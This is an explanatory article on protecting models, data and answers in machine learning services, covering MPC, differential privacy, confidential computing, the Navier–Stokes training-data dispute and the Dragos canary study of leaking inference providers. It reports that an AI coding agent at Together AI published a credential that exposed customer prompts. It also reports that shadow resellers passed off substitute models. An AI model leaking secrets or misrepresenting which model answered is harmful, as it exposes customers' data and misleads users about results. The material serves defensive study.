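# Secure machine learning as a service for collaborative research: protecting models, data and answers among parties who do not trust each other

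## The parties, what each must protect, and from whom

Machine learning as a service means running a trained model on a remote computer and offering access to it over a network. A user sends data, such as a photograph, a question or a table of measurements, and the service returns the answer the model computes. The model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its makers obtain by training it on examples. Secure machine learning as a service is the set of methods that make this exchange possible among parties who will not show one another what they contribute. The methods come from cryptography, processor design and statistics, and some are decades older than the models they now protect.

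Research collaborations often run into this problem. Suppose a laboratory has spent years training a model that predicts a material's properties from measurements of it. A second laboratory has measurements of samples it has not yet patented and wants predictions for them. The two rent computers from a cloud company. The first laboratory is the *model owner*, the second is the *data owner*, and the cloud company is the *host*, meaning whoever operates the machines that run the model on the data. *Secure Collaborative Environment for Seamless Sharing of Scientific Knowledge* describes a similar service that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States built for neutron-scattering data.

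Each of the obvious arrangements exposes the model, the data or both. *PrivDNN* (2026), which proposes encrypting part of a model, gives the example of a small hospital that wants to use a company's cancer classifier. Sending the hospital's records to the company keeps the model secret but exposes the patients' data, and US health privacy law may forbid it. Sending the model to the hospital instead protects the data but exposes the model. A third party that receives both in readable form can copy both. The two laboratories have the same choices, except that their data describe unpatented samples rather than patients.

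### What each party stands to lose

The model owner's chief asset is the weights. Anyone who copies them has the model without doing the years of work or paying for the computing. The rest of a model's design is often public, so *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a scheme for private queries to cloud language models, keeps every step that uses the weights on the provider's hardware and lets the customer see the other steps.

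Weights can also carry somebody else's secrets. Ozga, Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *Perun*, a system for businesses that want to do machine learning jointly, point to work that extracted images from a face-recognition model, and the images looked suspiciously like photographs from its training set. The training data are therefore an asset in their own right, often with a different owner. If the model laboratory trained on measurements that five universities lent it, those universities are data owners too, and a theft of the weights may harm them. (Ozga and his co-authors count five kinds of stakeholder, because they list separately the people who wrote the training code and the people who wrote the code that serves the model. In the example the model owner plays both parts.)

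The second laboratory needs to protect both its measurements, which are the queries, and the answers. A prediction that an unpatented compound has some valuable property could be worth more to a competitor than the measurements behind it.

It also needs assurance that the right model ran, because a host could save money by quietly running a smaller one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass a customer's requests on to a well-known commercial model. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them closely. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 model endpoints tested, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen prompts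 with those of known models. Failing the test makes a swap probable but does not prove it, and grey-market resellers are a poor guide to how an established cloud company behaves. Still, this harms research, because neither the researchers who used these services nor the readers of their papers could know which model had produced the results.

A customer also cannot confirm which model is running by reading its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four language models from the text of the same models after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance, although earlier work had used the same method to tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A laboratory might therefore notice if a provider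 substituted an entirely different model but miss a quantized version of the same one.

### Why encrypted files are still exposed

Both laboratories can encrypt their files on a disk (data at rest) and while they cross a network (data in transit), and doing so is routine. This encryption does not protect data in use (in a processor and its memory while a program works on them). An ordinary program cannot multiply a measurement by a weight while both are encrypted, so the machine has to decrypt them into memory before the model can run, and the host can then read them. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of the virtual machines (simulated computers) that its customers rent. Cloud companies offer schemes in which customers supply their own encryption keys,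 but the provider uses those keys on the customer's behalf, so the customer must still trust the provider.

A host that controls the memory can change its contents as well as read them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from an industry body, uses the usual terms, defining confidentiality as stopping unauthorised viewing and integrity as preventing or detecting unauthorised changes. Either can fail without the other. A host that copies the weights but runs the model faithfully breaks only confidentiality. If it instead runs a cheaper model without looking at the samples, it breaks only integrity, and keeping the samples secret would not prevent this.

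### How badly the parties might behave

Any claim that a system is secure assumes something about how the parties may misbehave. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol, the agreed sequence of steps, but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A *malicious* party may also break the protocol, for instance by sending false inputs. In the example, a semi-honest cloud company runs the right model on the right measurements but keeps a copy of everything that passes through memory. A malicious company might also alter the measurements or replace the model.

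Sharma and Chen (2020), in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, surveyed methods for training models on protected data and found that most assume the milder case, a semi-honest cloud. This assumption is reasonable for an established company that is bound by contracts and may have a few curious employees. It is much less reasonable for an intruder who has taken over the company's machines and has no reason to follow the protocol. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed a middle category of parties who will cheat unless they are likely to be caught, which may describe many real organisations better.

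"The host" covers several possible attackers. ANSSI's list includes another customer on the same physical machine, a rogue administrator, someone with physical access to the hardware, and the chip's manufacturer or a supplier of its parts. A protection that stops the first two may not stop the others. Anyone who controls the machine can also switch it off, whatever protection is running on it.

Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, describe limits that apply even to protocols that withstand malicious parties. Nothing can stop a party from refusing to take part or from supplying a false input. If the model laboratory supplies the weights of last year's inferior model, even a flawless protocol will use them. With only two parties, one may also collect its result and quit before the other receives anything, and no general protocol can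 prevent this.

*Collusion* is a separate danger, in which parties assumed to be independent secretly pool what they hold. Even semi-honest parties, who follow every rule, can collude. Lindell and Pinkas illustrate this with a simple way of adding up private numbers. Suppose four laboratories hold 12, 7, 30 and 5 samples of some material and want to learn only the total. Laboratory A picks a secret random number, say 1,000, adds its own 12 and passes 1,012 to B. B adds 7 and passes on 1,019, C adds 30 and passes on 1,049, and D adds 5 and returns 1,054 to A, which subtracts the 1,000 and announces 54. No laboratory acting alone learns another's count. But if B and D share the totals they saw, they can subtract the 1,019 that B sent to C from the 1,049 that D received and learn that C holds 30.

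### Three leaks that are easy to confuse

When the second laboratory asks whether its samples would be safe, it could mean safe from the host, from the model owner while the computation runs, or from whoever receives the result. These are different questions, but people often present a good answer to one as an answer to all three.

The host can read the contents of memory unless they are hidden, and even then it can learn about the data if a program looks up different places in memory for different inputs. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) redesigns common learning algorithms so that the pattern of memory access is the same whatever the data. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system for running models on encrypted queries, does not guarantee to hide the size of the input, the length of the output or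 the identity of the model, all of which a server may be able to infer from the structure of the computation.

**What the other parties see during the computation.** To get a joint result, parties usually have to exchange messages, which can reveal more than the result does. Suppose the two laboratories want to know whether they hold any of the same compounds. To hide the names, each runs its list through a hash function, which turns a name into a fixed string of seemingly random characters, and they compare the strings. Because the same name always produces the same string, either laboratory can hash every compound in a chemistry handbook and look for matches in the other's list. Lindell and Pinkas count this use of hashing among the common errors in published protocols. They compare a real protocol with an imaginary one in which a perfectly trustworthy outsider collects everyone's inputs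 and returns only the results. The real protocol is secure if no party can do more harm in it than in the imaginary one.

**What the answer itself reveals.** Even a perfectly trustworthy outsider who did the computation would have to hand over the result, and the result can reveal private data. If two people securely compute the average of their salaries, each can double it and subtract their own salary to learn the other's, even though the protocol itself leaked nothing. Trained models have subtler versions of this problem. A customer may rebuild part of the model from its answers to many queries (*model extraction*), or work out from its behaviour whether a given record was in the training data (*membership inference*).

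In a guide to privacy technology for statistical offices, the United Nations (2023) distinguishes *input privacy*, which protects the data going into a computation, from *output privacy*, which protects against what the results reveal. Encryption and special hardware provide input privacy, but they do not make an answer safe to release. Like most systems of its kind, the one by Jayashankar and colleagues relies on other defences to prevent theft of the model through its answers.

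### Whom each protection still asks one to trust

Every protection adds some *overhead*, which is the extra time, traffic or memory it uses, or the accuracy it loses, compared with no protection. Each also still requires the laboratories to trust somebody, and who that is usually differs from one protection to another.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Running software inside one is called *confidential computing*, and *attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running there. If the laboratories use a TEE, they must trust the chip's maker and its built-in software, as must the mutually suspicious companies in *AgenTEE* (2026), a design for running AI agents on phones and similar devices. The laboratories must also trust anyone with physical access to the machine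 because, according to ANSSI, chip vendors do not promise to resist physical attacks.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server compute on data without decrypting them, so the data owner can keep a query secret without trusting the host's hardware or staff. In the usual arrangement, though, the server holds the weights in readable form, so the model owner must trust the host or run the server itself. The data owner must still trust the server to perform the right computation.

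*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) lets several machines compute a result together without revealing the inputs to any of them. It often uses *secret sharing*, which splits each number into random-looking pieces. Many of the faster designs depend on the machines' operators not colluding, and Sharma and Chen warn that collusion exposes both the training data and the model.

*Federated learning* is a training method in which participants build a shared model by exchanging model updates while their data stay where they are. Each participant has to trust whoever receives its updates, because the updates can reveal information about the data that produced them.

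*Differential privacy* mathematically limits how much any one record can change the released result, usually by adding random noise. It protects individual records from the people who receive the result, but in its ordinary form the data owners must still trust whoever holds the raw records and adds the noise.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets whoever ran a computation prove that it was correct without revealing the secret inputs, so the model owner could show that it used the agreed weights without revealing them. But the data owner must trust the model owner with the query, because the model owner has to see it to run the model.

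The most common protection is still a contract, under which the host or another third party receives readable data and promises to look after them. One such promise is *zero data retention*, a provider's undertaking not to keep prompts or answers after processing them. The laboratories must trust the provider's word, its staff and its defences against intruders. The United Nations guide observes that an agreement can settle who is to blame and who pays, but does not stop an insider or a cyber-attack.

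## The Navier–Stokes dispute: unpublished research inside a commercial AI service

In 2026 two mathematicians put their unpublished drafts into an OpenAI product, relying on the company's rules about customers' text. That September OpenAI announced that its own model had solved a famous problem closely related to theirs. The dispute that followed was about whether the drafts had contributed to the solution. The mathematicians were the data owners, and OpenAI was both the model owner and, in practice, the host.

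The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official description lists four acceptable results, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. C and D both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*), and much of the later argument was about that force.

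### How the two efforts met

Tristan Buckmaster is a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Buckmaster describes their work as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups in fluids under an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge used several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying that they put all their drafts into Codex "for the whole of this project".

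By his account, progress was slow for most of a year. Then, on 15 August, they obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). A week later they confirmed the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. They did not publish at once because they wanted to write a version that people could read.

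*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's side. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, so they set the model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of the model as agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Some groups of agents worked on versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and others on C and D. OpenAI also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. The researchers then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved versions C and D. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

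The two sides were in contact by then. Buckmaster had heard the rumours too, and he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September and spoke to them on 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had given the model only the problem statement, and that he learned about the team, the easier problems and the enormous amount of computing only during the calls. The calls went badly. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pushed to leave Alpöge off the authorship because he works for Anthropic. OpenAI describes the same contact as an offer to release the results together and to recognise the pair's priority.

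Buckmaster announced the pair's results, and OpenAI followed 12 hours later, on 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI credited the pair with the forced Euler result and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

### What OpenAI denied and what it left open

During the calls, Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as writing that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

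In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work by any means before the pair released it, or that anyone had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. De-identified data are data without the names and other details that tie them to a person.

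A day later OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger statement, which Smithsonian Magazine reproduces. It called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had affected the system, through training or otherwise. The two statements can both be true because the second covers only those two months. Counted back from early September, that period includes the August breakthrough, so if OpenAI is right, the most important drafts had no influence on the system. The statement does not cover the earlier months of the project or any prompts that Alpöge may have sent.

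### Whether the rules allowed training on the drafts

According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on data from its business products or the API (the interface through which customers' own programs send requests to the model). Mills reports the same division between enterprise customers and personal accounts.

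Buckmaster says he paid for his group's AI tools from his research funds. Neither he nor OpenAI, in its announcement, states which kind of account the pair used or whether they had opted out of training, so an outsider cannot tell whether the rules allowed OpenAI to train on the drafts. If the pair used personal accounts with the default settings, OpenAI could have trained on their unpublished mathematics without breaking any promise. Academics who buy their own subscriptions may be more exposed to this than a company's staff, whose data is not used for training by default.

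### Why neither side could prove its case

Buckmaster's evidence was circumstantial. OpenAI started work just as rumours about him and Alpöge were spreading, and it reached its result using a smooth outside force, an approach he says almost nobody else was trying. OpenAI can explain both facts without the drafts. It says the rumours prompted the effort, and a rumour alone suggests that a problem is ready to be solved. The agents could have arrived at the force from the published research and the four versions of the problem, all of which they had. Popular AI notes that OpenAI's 166-page paper places its construction in a line of work that includes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's.

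Comparing the proofs does not settle the question either. According to Live Science, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appear to be different, but Buckmaster disputes this. Even a clear answer would prove little, because two groups that start from the same papers may well find similar proofs independently, and a model that had learned a useful trick from someone's draft could use it to prove something else.

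OpenAI had the harder task of proving that something had not happened. It could search its records for anyone who had opened the pair's sessions, but outsiders could not verify what it found. Ruling out use in training is harder still, because a model's weights contain no list of the texts it was trained on. De-identification probably adds to the difficulty. Removing names and account details protects customers from curious staff, but it may also remove the labels the company would need to find a particular customer's text. The text could also have had an indirect effect, for example by improving an older model whose answers then helped to train the new one. Outsiders could not use membership inference to look for traces of the drafts, because OpenAI had not released the model.

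Either side could easily have supplied some of the missing evidence by publishing the type of account and its training setting. If the setting excluded training, the only remaining question would have been whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

To answer that, an auditor would have needed two kinds of record. One is a log of every time a person or program opened a customer's sessions, kept so that the company cannot later edit it without detection. The company can do this by regularly giving an outsider a hash of the log, because any later change to the log would produce a different hash. The auditor could then have examined the entries for 1 to 5 September, although the log would miss any access that bypassed the logging software.

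The other record is a list of everything that went into training, with the source and date of each item. Matching the drafts against the list by hash would catch only exact copies, since changing one word changes the hash. So the list would also have to show which original each edited or de-identified text came from. OpenAI's second statement suggests that the company had some such record, perhaps just a date after which no customer text entered training. If it had published the date and let an auditor confirm it, others could have checked the two-month claim.

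The agents' messages, 2.7 million of them for Navier–Stokes, might show when the decisive idea first came up and whether an agent had just read a relevant paper. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts and, later, the proof. But if an agent proposed the idea without such a prompt from its reading, its messages would not show where in its training the idea came from. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the drafts and see whether it still solved the problem. Mills reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving it once, before any retraining, in the "millions of dollars". A single failure by the retrained model might also be bad luck.

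It would have been simpler if OpenAI had been unable to keep the drafts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that by November the company was testing private inference, a service that cannot keep what users submit.

### Zero data retention

OpenAI already offered some customers a stronger promise than an opt-out. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published three weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, the company told eligible API customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Its staff cannot review the content, and it does not train on enterprise customers' data unless they explicitly opt in. There is an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and for the reports that the law requires. (The same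 announcement previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated check for misuse across related requests.)

Opting out of training is a much weaker protection than having the provider keep no data, because the text can stay on the provider's machines, where an employee may read it or an intruder may steal it. If the provider really keeps nothing, it has nothing to train on later and there is much less to steal.

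The exact wording varies, even within one company. OpenRouter passes customers' requests from a single interface to many *inference providers*, the companies that run the models. Its documentation page *Zero Data Retention* defines the term as a provider not storing data "for any period of time". In another passage, OpenRouter promises only "no routine storage" after processing, again with an exception for child abuse material. The second wording allows storage that a provider does not consider routine.

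Under either definition, the customer has no ordinary way to check, because the provider returns the same answer whether it deletes the prompt or secretly copies it.

### Fake secrets in two million prompts

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, found a partial way to check. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained *canaries*, fake secrets that nobody has an honest reason to use. They included working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and web addresses that appeared nowhere else. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) also lists passwords and server names. Because every canary was unique, the team could trace any attempt to use one back to the prompt that somebody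 had read.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into three providers, the earliest in mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, according to Constantin, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed them together with Dragos's own.

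Some of the requests stolen at the other two providers carried a zero-data-retention flag, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Those providers may still have kept their promise, because the flag governs only what a provider keeps after it has answered, and an intruder on the machine can copy a prompt while the model is still processing it.

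Some leaks did not require a break-in. One marketplace, which Dragos did not name, sends each request to the reseller offering the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep what customers send. The people the team traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, trying to log in to its test servers one attempt at a time.

There is more direct evidence about retention in another case. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Such visits are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the use of a stolen key, because an automatic security scanner may be responsible. Dragos also recorded visits from large US providers. After OpenRouter announced its findings, MiniMax, a Chinese model developer,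 attributed such visits to its security monitoring, which had extracted addresses from some requests, including some with the zero-data-retention flag, stored them in logs and opened some of them. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the visits to the addresses. It had still stored part of what customers sent under a promise of no storage, apparently without meaning to.

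Ordinary engineering work can cause the same problem. Together AI, another provider, told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had saved samples of prompts for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the private store where the samples were kept. An intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

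On 22 November, OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified the customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's entry point for one model), in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and is adapting the canary method to keep testing providers. It did not name the three removed providers, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

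Neither OpenRouter nor the anoni.net community gives the number of providers that Dragos tested, so their accounts do not show what share of the industry is leaking. The count of three is also a minimum, because the method catches only thieves who use the passwords they steal. It would miss one who collected research and ignored the passwords.

For the same reason, canaries could not have settled the Navier–Stokes dispute. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had hidden fake keys in their drafts, they might have learned that an intruder had been reading them, but not whether a model had absorbed the mathematics. Using an idea from a proof does not alert the proof's author.

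Forwarding a request makes the customer's position worse, because every company that handles it on the way to the model can see all of it. OpenRouter's customers can restrict requests to endpoints with zero-data-retention status, and can separately exclude providers that may store data. If they only switch off training in the account settings, requests can still go to providers that keep them. The anoni.net community suggests that people who do not write code give sensitive material directly to the company that runs the service rather than through a reseller. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex directly, which protected them from resellers but left their question about OpenAI itself unanswered.

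Running an open model on one's own computer avoids the provider. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams local use makes sense only for the most sensitive work. The two mathematicians would also have had to work without Codex and Claude.

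## Oak Ridge's neutron-scattering service: a private model run on private data

A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to build a service whose machines could not read the data they processed. Buckmaster and Alpöge, by contrast, had to trust OpenAI because its machines could read their drafts. In an early feasibility study, published in conference proceedings in 2022, the Oak Ridge team protected the model, its training data and the customer's measurements, and recorded the drawbacks of each protection.

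### Secret samples at a public facility

Oak Ridge runs the Spallation Neutron Source, which fires beams of neutrons at samples. In small-angle neutron scattering, the neutrons pass through a sample and leave a pattern on a detector, from which scientists work out the size and shape of the structures inside the sample. Universities and companies book time on the instruments, and the facility's scientists help them use that time well.

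In *Secure Collaborative Environment for Seamless Sharing of Scientific Knowledge*, Srikanth Yoginath and his colleagues give the example of a company that comes to the facility to measure secret drug formulations. The company wants to keep the data from outsiders, but the facility's scientists need to know whether the measurements are going well. If the signal is weak, they might suggest a longer exposure or a more concentrated sample. If the molecules have clumped together, the company should find out before it uses the rest of its booking on spoiled samples. At present, the scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and the facility isolates the instrument and the data, which takes a long time to arrange.

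The team proposed a classifier that takes a detector image and returns only a label, such as "low intensity". Oak Ridge would own the model and the company would own the data. The company would not have to show anyone its images, and Oak Ridge would not have to hand over a model it may have trained on other customers' measurements.

The plan uses secure multi-party computation (MPC) to protect the image and the weights, and differential privacy to protect the training images. *PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) combines the same two methods for hospitals that want to pool their models' predictions, but it adds the noise for differential privacy to the answers rather than during training.

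The Oak Ridge plan has a gap that neither method closes. The facility's own detector records the images, so they exist in readable form on its hardware before anyone can encrypt them. The company would have to control the computer attached to the detector or keep relying on isolation. The study did not face this problem because the team used its own calibration measurements and two of its own unpublished experiments instead of a company's data.

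### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

For the MPC, the team used TF Encrypted, free software that Dahl, Mancuso and colleagues built for this purpose and presented in *Private Machine Learning in TensorFlow using Secure Computation* (2018). It relies on *additive secret sharing*. The owner of a number splits it into two shares, one chosen at random, that add up to the number, and gives each share to a different server. The servers calculate modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

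Take 101 as the fixed number. The company can share a pixel value of 7 by giving 60 to server A and 48 to server B, because 60 + 48 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. Server A learns nothing from the 60, which the company picked at random. Server B learns nothing from the 48 either, because every pixel value from 0 to 100 could have produced it and none is more likely to have done so than another. (Real systems use a much larger number, often 2^64, and turn fractions into whole numbers by scaling and rounding them.)

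The servers can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages. Suppose Oak Ridge splits a weight of 5 into shares of 90 for server A and 16 for server B. Server A adds its shares of the 7 and the 5 and gets 150, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101. Server B does the same and gets 64. Together these make 113, which leaves a remainder of 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

Multiplication is harder because some of the products involve numbers held by different servers. Written out in shares, 7 × 5 is (60 + 48) × (90 + 16), and neither server holds both factors of 60 × 16 or of 48 × 90. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a *triple* of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. A third machine, often called the dealer, makes the triple before the company's image arrives and gives each server a share of each number.

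Let x be the pixel value 7 and y the weight 5, and let the triple be (3, 4, 12). The servers subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, and their shares of b from their shares of y. They then send each other the results, so both learn the differences d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = 1. Since x is a + d and y is b + e, the product is

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 12 + 4·4 + 1·3 + 4·1 = 35.

Each server can work out its own share of this sum, because it knows d and e and holds shares of a, b and c. Only one server, here server A, adds the last term, d·e.

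| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (pixel) | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| y (weight) | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 80 | 24 | 3 |
| b | 50 | 55 | 4 |
| c = a·b | 30 | 83 | 12 |
| d = x − a, opened | 81 | 24 | 4 |
| e = y − b, opened | 40 | 62 | 1 |
| x·y | 11 | 24 | 35 |

Opening d and e is safe because a and b are random and the servers do not know them. An opened value of 4 could come from any pixel value, depending on a. But Dahl (2017) points out in *The SPDZ Protocol, Part 1* that this holds only if the servers use each triple once. If they reused a = 3 for a pixel value of 9, they would open a 6 and could tell that the two pixels differ by 2.

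The servers therefore need a constant supply of new triples, and they must exchange data whenever they multiply two secrets. In a neural network whose weights are secret, that happens in every layer. (TF Encrypted saves some traffic by preparing triples for whole tables of numbers at once.)

Neural networks also have to compare numbers. A very common step, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, but one server's share doesn't reveal whether a value is negative. If server A holds 60, the secret is 7 when server B holds 48, but −7 (94 modulo 101) when server B holds 34. In their own tests, Dahl and his co-authors avoided the comparison by replacing ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only addition and multiplication. Their small networks for recognising handwritten digits took between 14 and 211 milliseconds per answer.

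### Training with clipped gradients and added noise

MPC does not prevent membership inference, in which a rival might learn from the model's answers that a company had measured a particular compound.

Differential privacy puts a number on this risk. Let M be the training procedure, which involves random choices, so that it can produce different models from the same data. Let D be a set of training images and D′ the same set with one image added or removed. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

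Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one image can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 1 it is about 2.7.

This is done by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of images and calculates a *gradient* for each, which is a list of the changes to the weights that would reduce the error on that image. It then uses the average gradient to adjust the weights. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes the private version of this step. The computer first *clips* the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a maximum length C to that length. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The computer then sums the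 clipped gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the total, with a standard deviation of C times a chosen *noise multiplier*. Finally, it divides the noisy total by the number of images in the batch and uses the result to adjust the weights.

Clipping limits how much any single image can change the weights, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Each step reveals a little more about the images, so ε rises as training continues.

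### What the team built and measured

The team sorted its detector images into six classes:

- sharp peaks, from silver behenate, a calibration material
- background, meaning low-intensity samples such as water and buffer solutions
- rod-like particles, from a compound that assembles itself into rods
- globular particles, from the protein hexokinase
- strong intensity, from porous silica, another calibration material
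- transmission measurements, for which the beam goes straight through the sample

The researchers trained two standard image networks, the 16-layer VGG16 and the smaller VGG9, on Summit, Oak Ridge's supercomputer at the time. They ran the finished models on CADES, the laboratory's private cloud.

With differential privacy, VGG16's training accuracy levelled off at about 88%, compared with about 99% without it. The private run used a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier of 0.76, with ε = 9.35 and δ = 0.00179. VGG9 lost far more accuracy, falling from 96% to 66% on test images, and its ε was slightly higher, at 10.11.

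The errors also fell mainly on classes where facility staff most need help. The private VGG16 still recognised the two calibration materials and the transmission measurements, but it became unreliable on background, rods and globular particles. Staff hardly need help recognising their own calibration samples, but they do need to know when a customer's sample is giving almost no signal, which is what the background class indicates.

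More data would probably help. The noise added at each training step stays the same size regardless of batch size, so it matters less in a large batch, and large batches need many images. The team expected better results from bigger datasets for a similar reason, and estimated that Oak Ridge's three instruments of this type could produce more than 100,000 images a year. Private training took about twice as long as ordinary training, and up to five times as long with stronger privacy settings. The team still estimated that training on 100,000 images would take about 35 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), which is manageable for a national laboratory.

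MPC, by contrast, did not noticeably reduce accuracy (VGG9 scored 0.96 under MPC), but it was very slow. With VGG16 and images of 128 × 128 pixels, an answer took about 46 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds without protection. The three servers exchanged several hundred gigabytes to classify 50 images, or several gigabytes for each image of about one megabyte. Each server used up to 16 processor cores.

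For this service, 46 seconds may be acceptable. The instruments take about ten minutes per sample, so the label would arrive long before the next measurement finished. The traffic would be a bigger problem if the servers were in different places.

The team never ran the larger model, VGG16, with both protections at once. It used VGG16 without differential privacy for the 46-second test because differential privacy had not changed VGG9's speed. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but the only service the team tested with both protections used VGG9, and it got a third of its answers wrong.

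### What ε = 9.35 permits

Yoginath and colleagues note that practical applications typically use an ε between 0.1 and 10. They stopped training VGG16 after 35 passes through the data because more would have taken ε above 10. But ε is an exponent, so values near the top of that range allow a large loss of privacy. At an ε of 9.35, the factor e^ε is about 11,500.

Suppose a rival knows of a feature that would appear in only one in 20,000 models trained without a certain image. The guarantee allows that feature to appear in more than half of the models trained with the image. A rival who initially gave even odds that the image was in the training set could be more than 99.9% sure that it was after seeing the feature. A guarantee with ε = 1 would rule this out.

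The value of δ also gives weak protection. The team followed a rule that δ should be at most one divided by the number of training images, and 0.00179 is about 1/559, which suggests a training set of no more than about 560 images. Under this rule, a laboratory that published one of its 559 images at random would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/559, even though it would completely expose one customer's image. A δ far below one divided by the number of images would exclude such schemes.

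Both numbers are upper limits, and a real attacker might well learn much less from the Oak Ridge model. But a company deciding whether to let its measurements into the training set would be relying on the limit, which guarantees very little protection.

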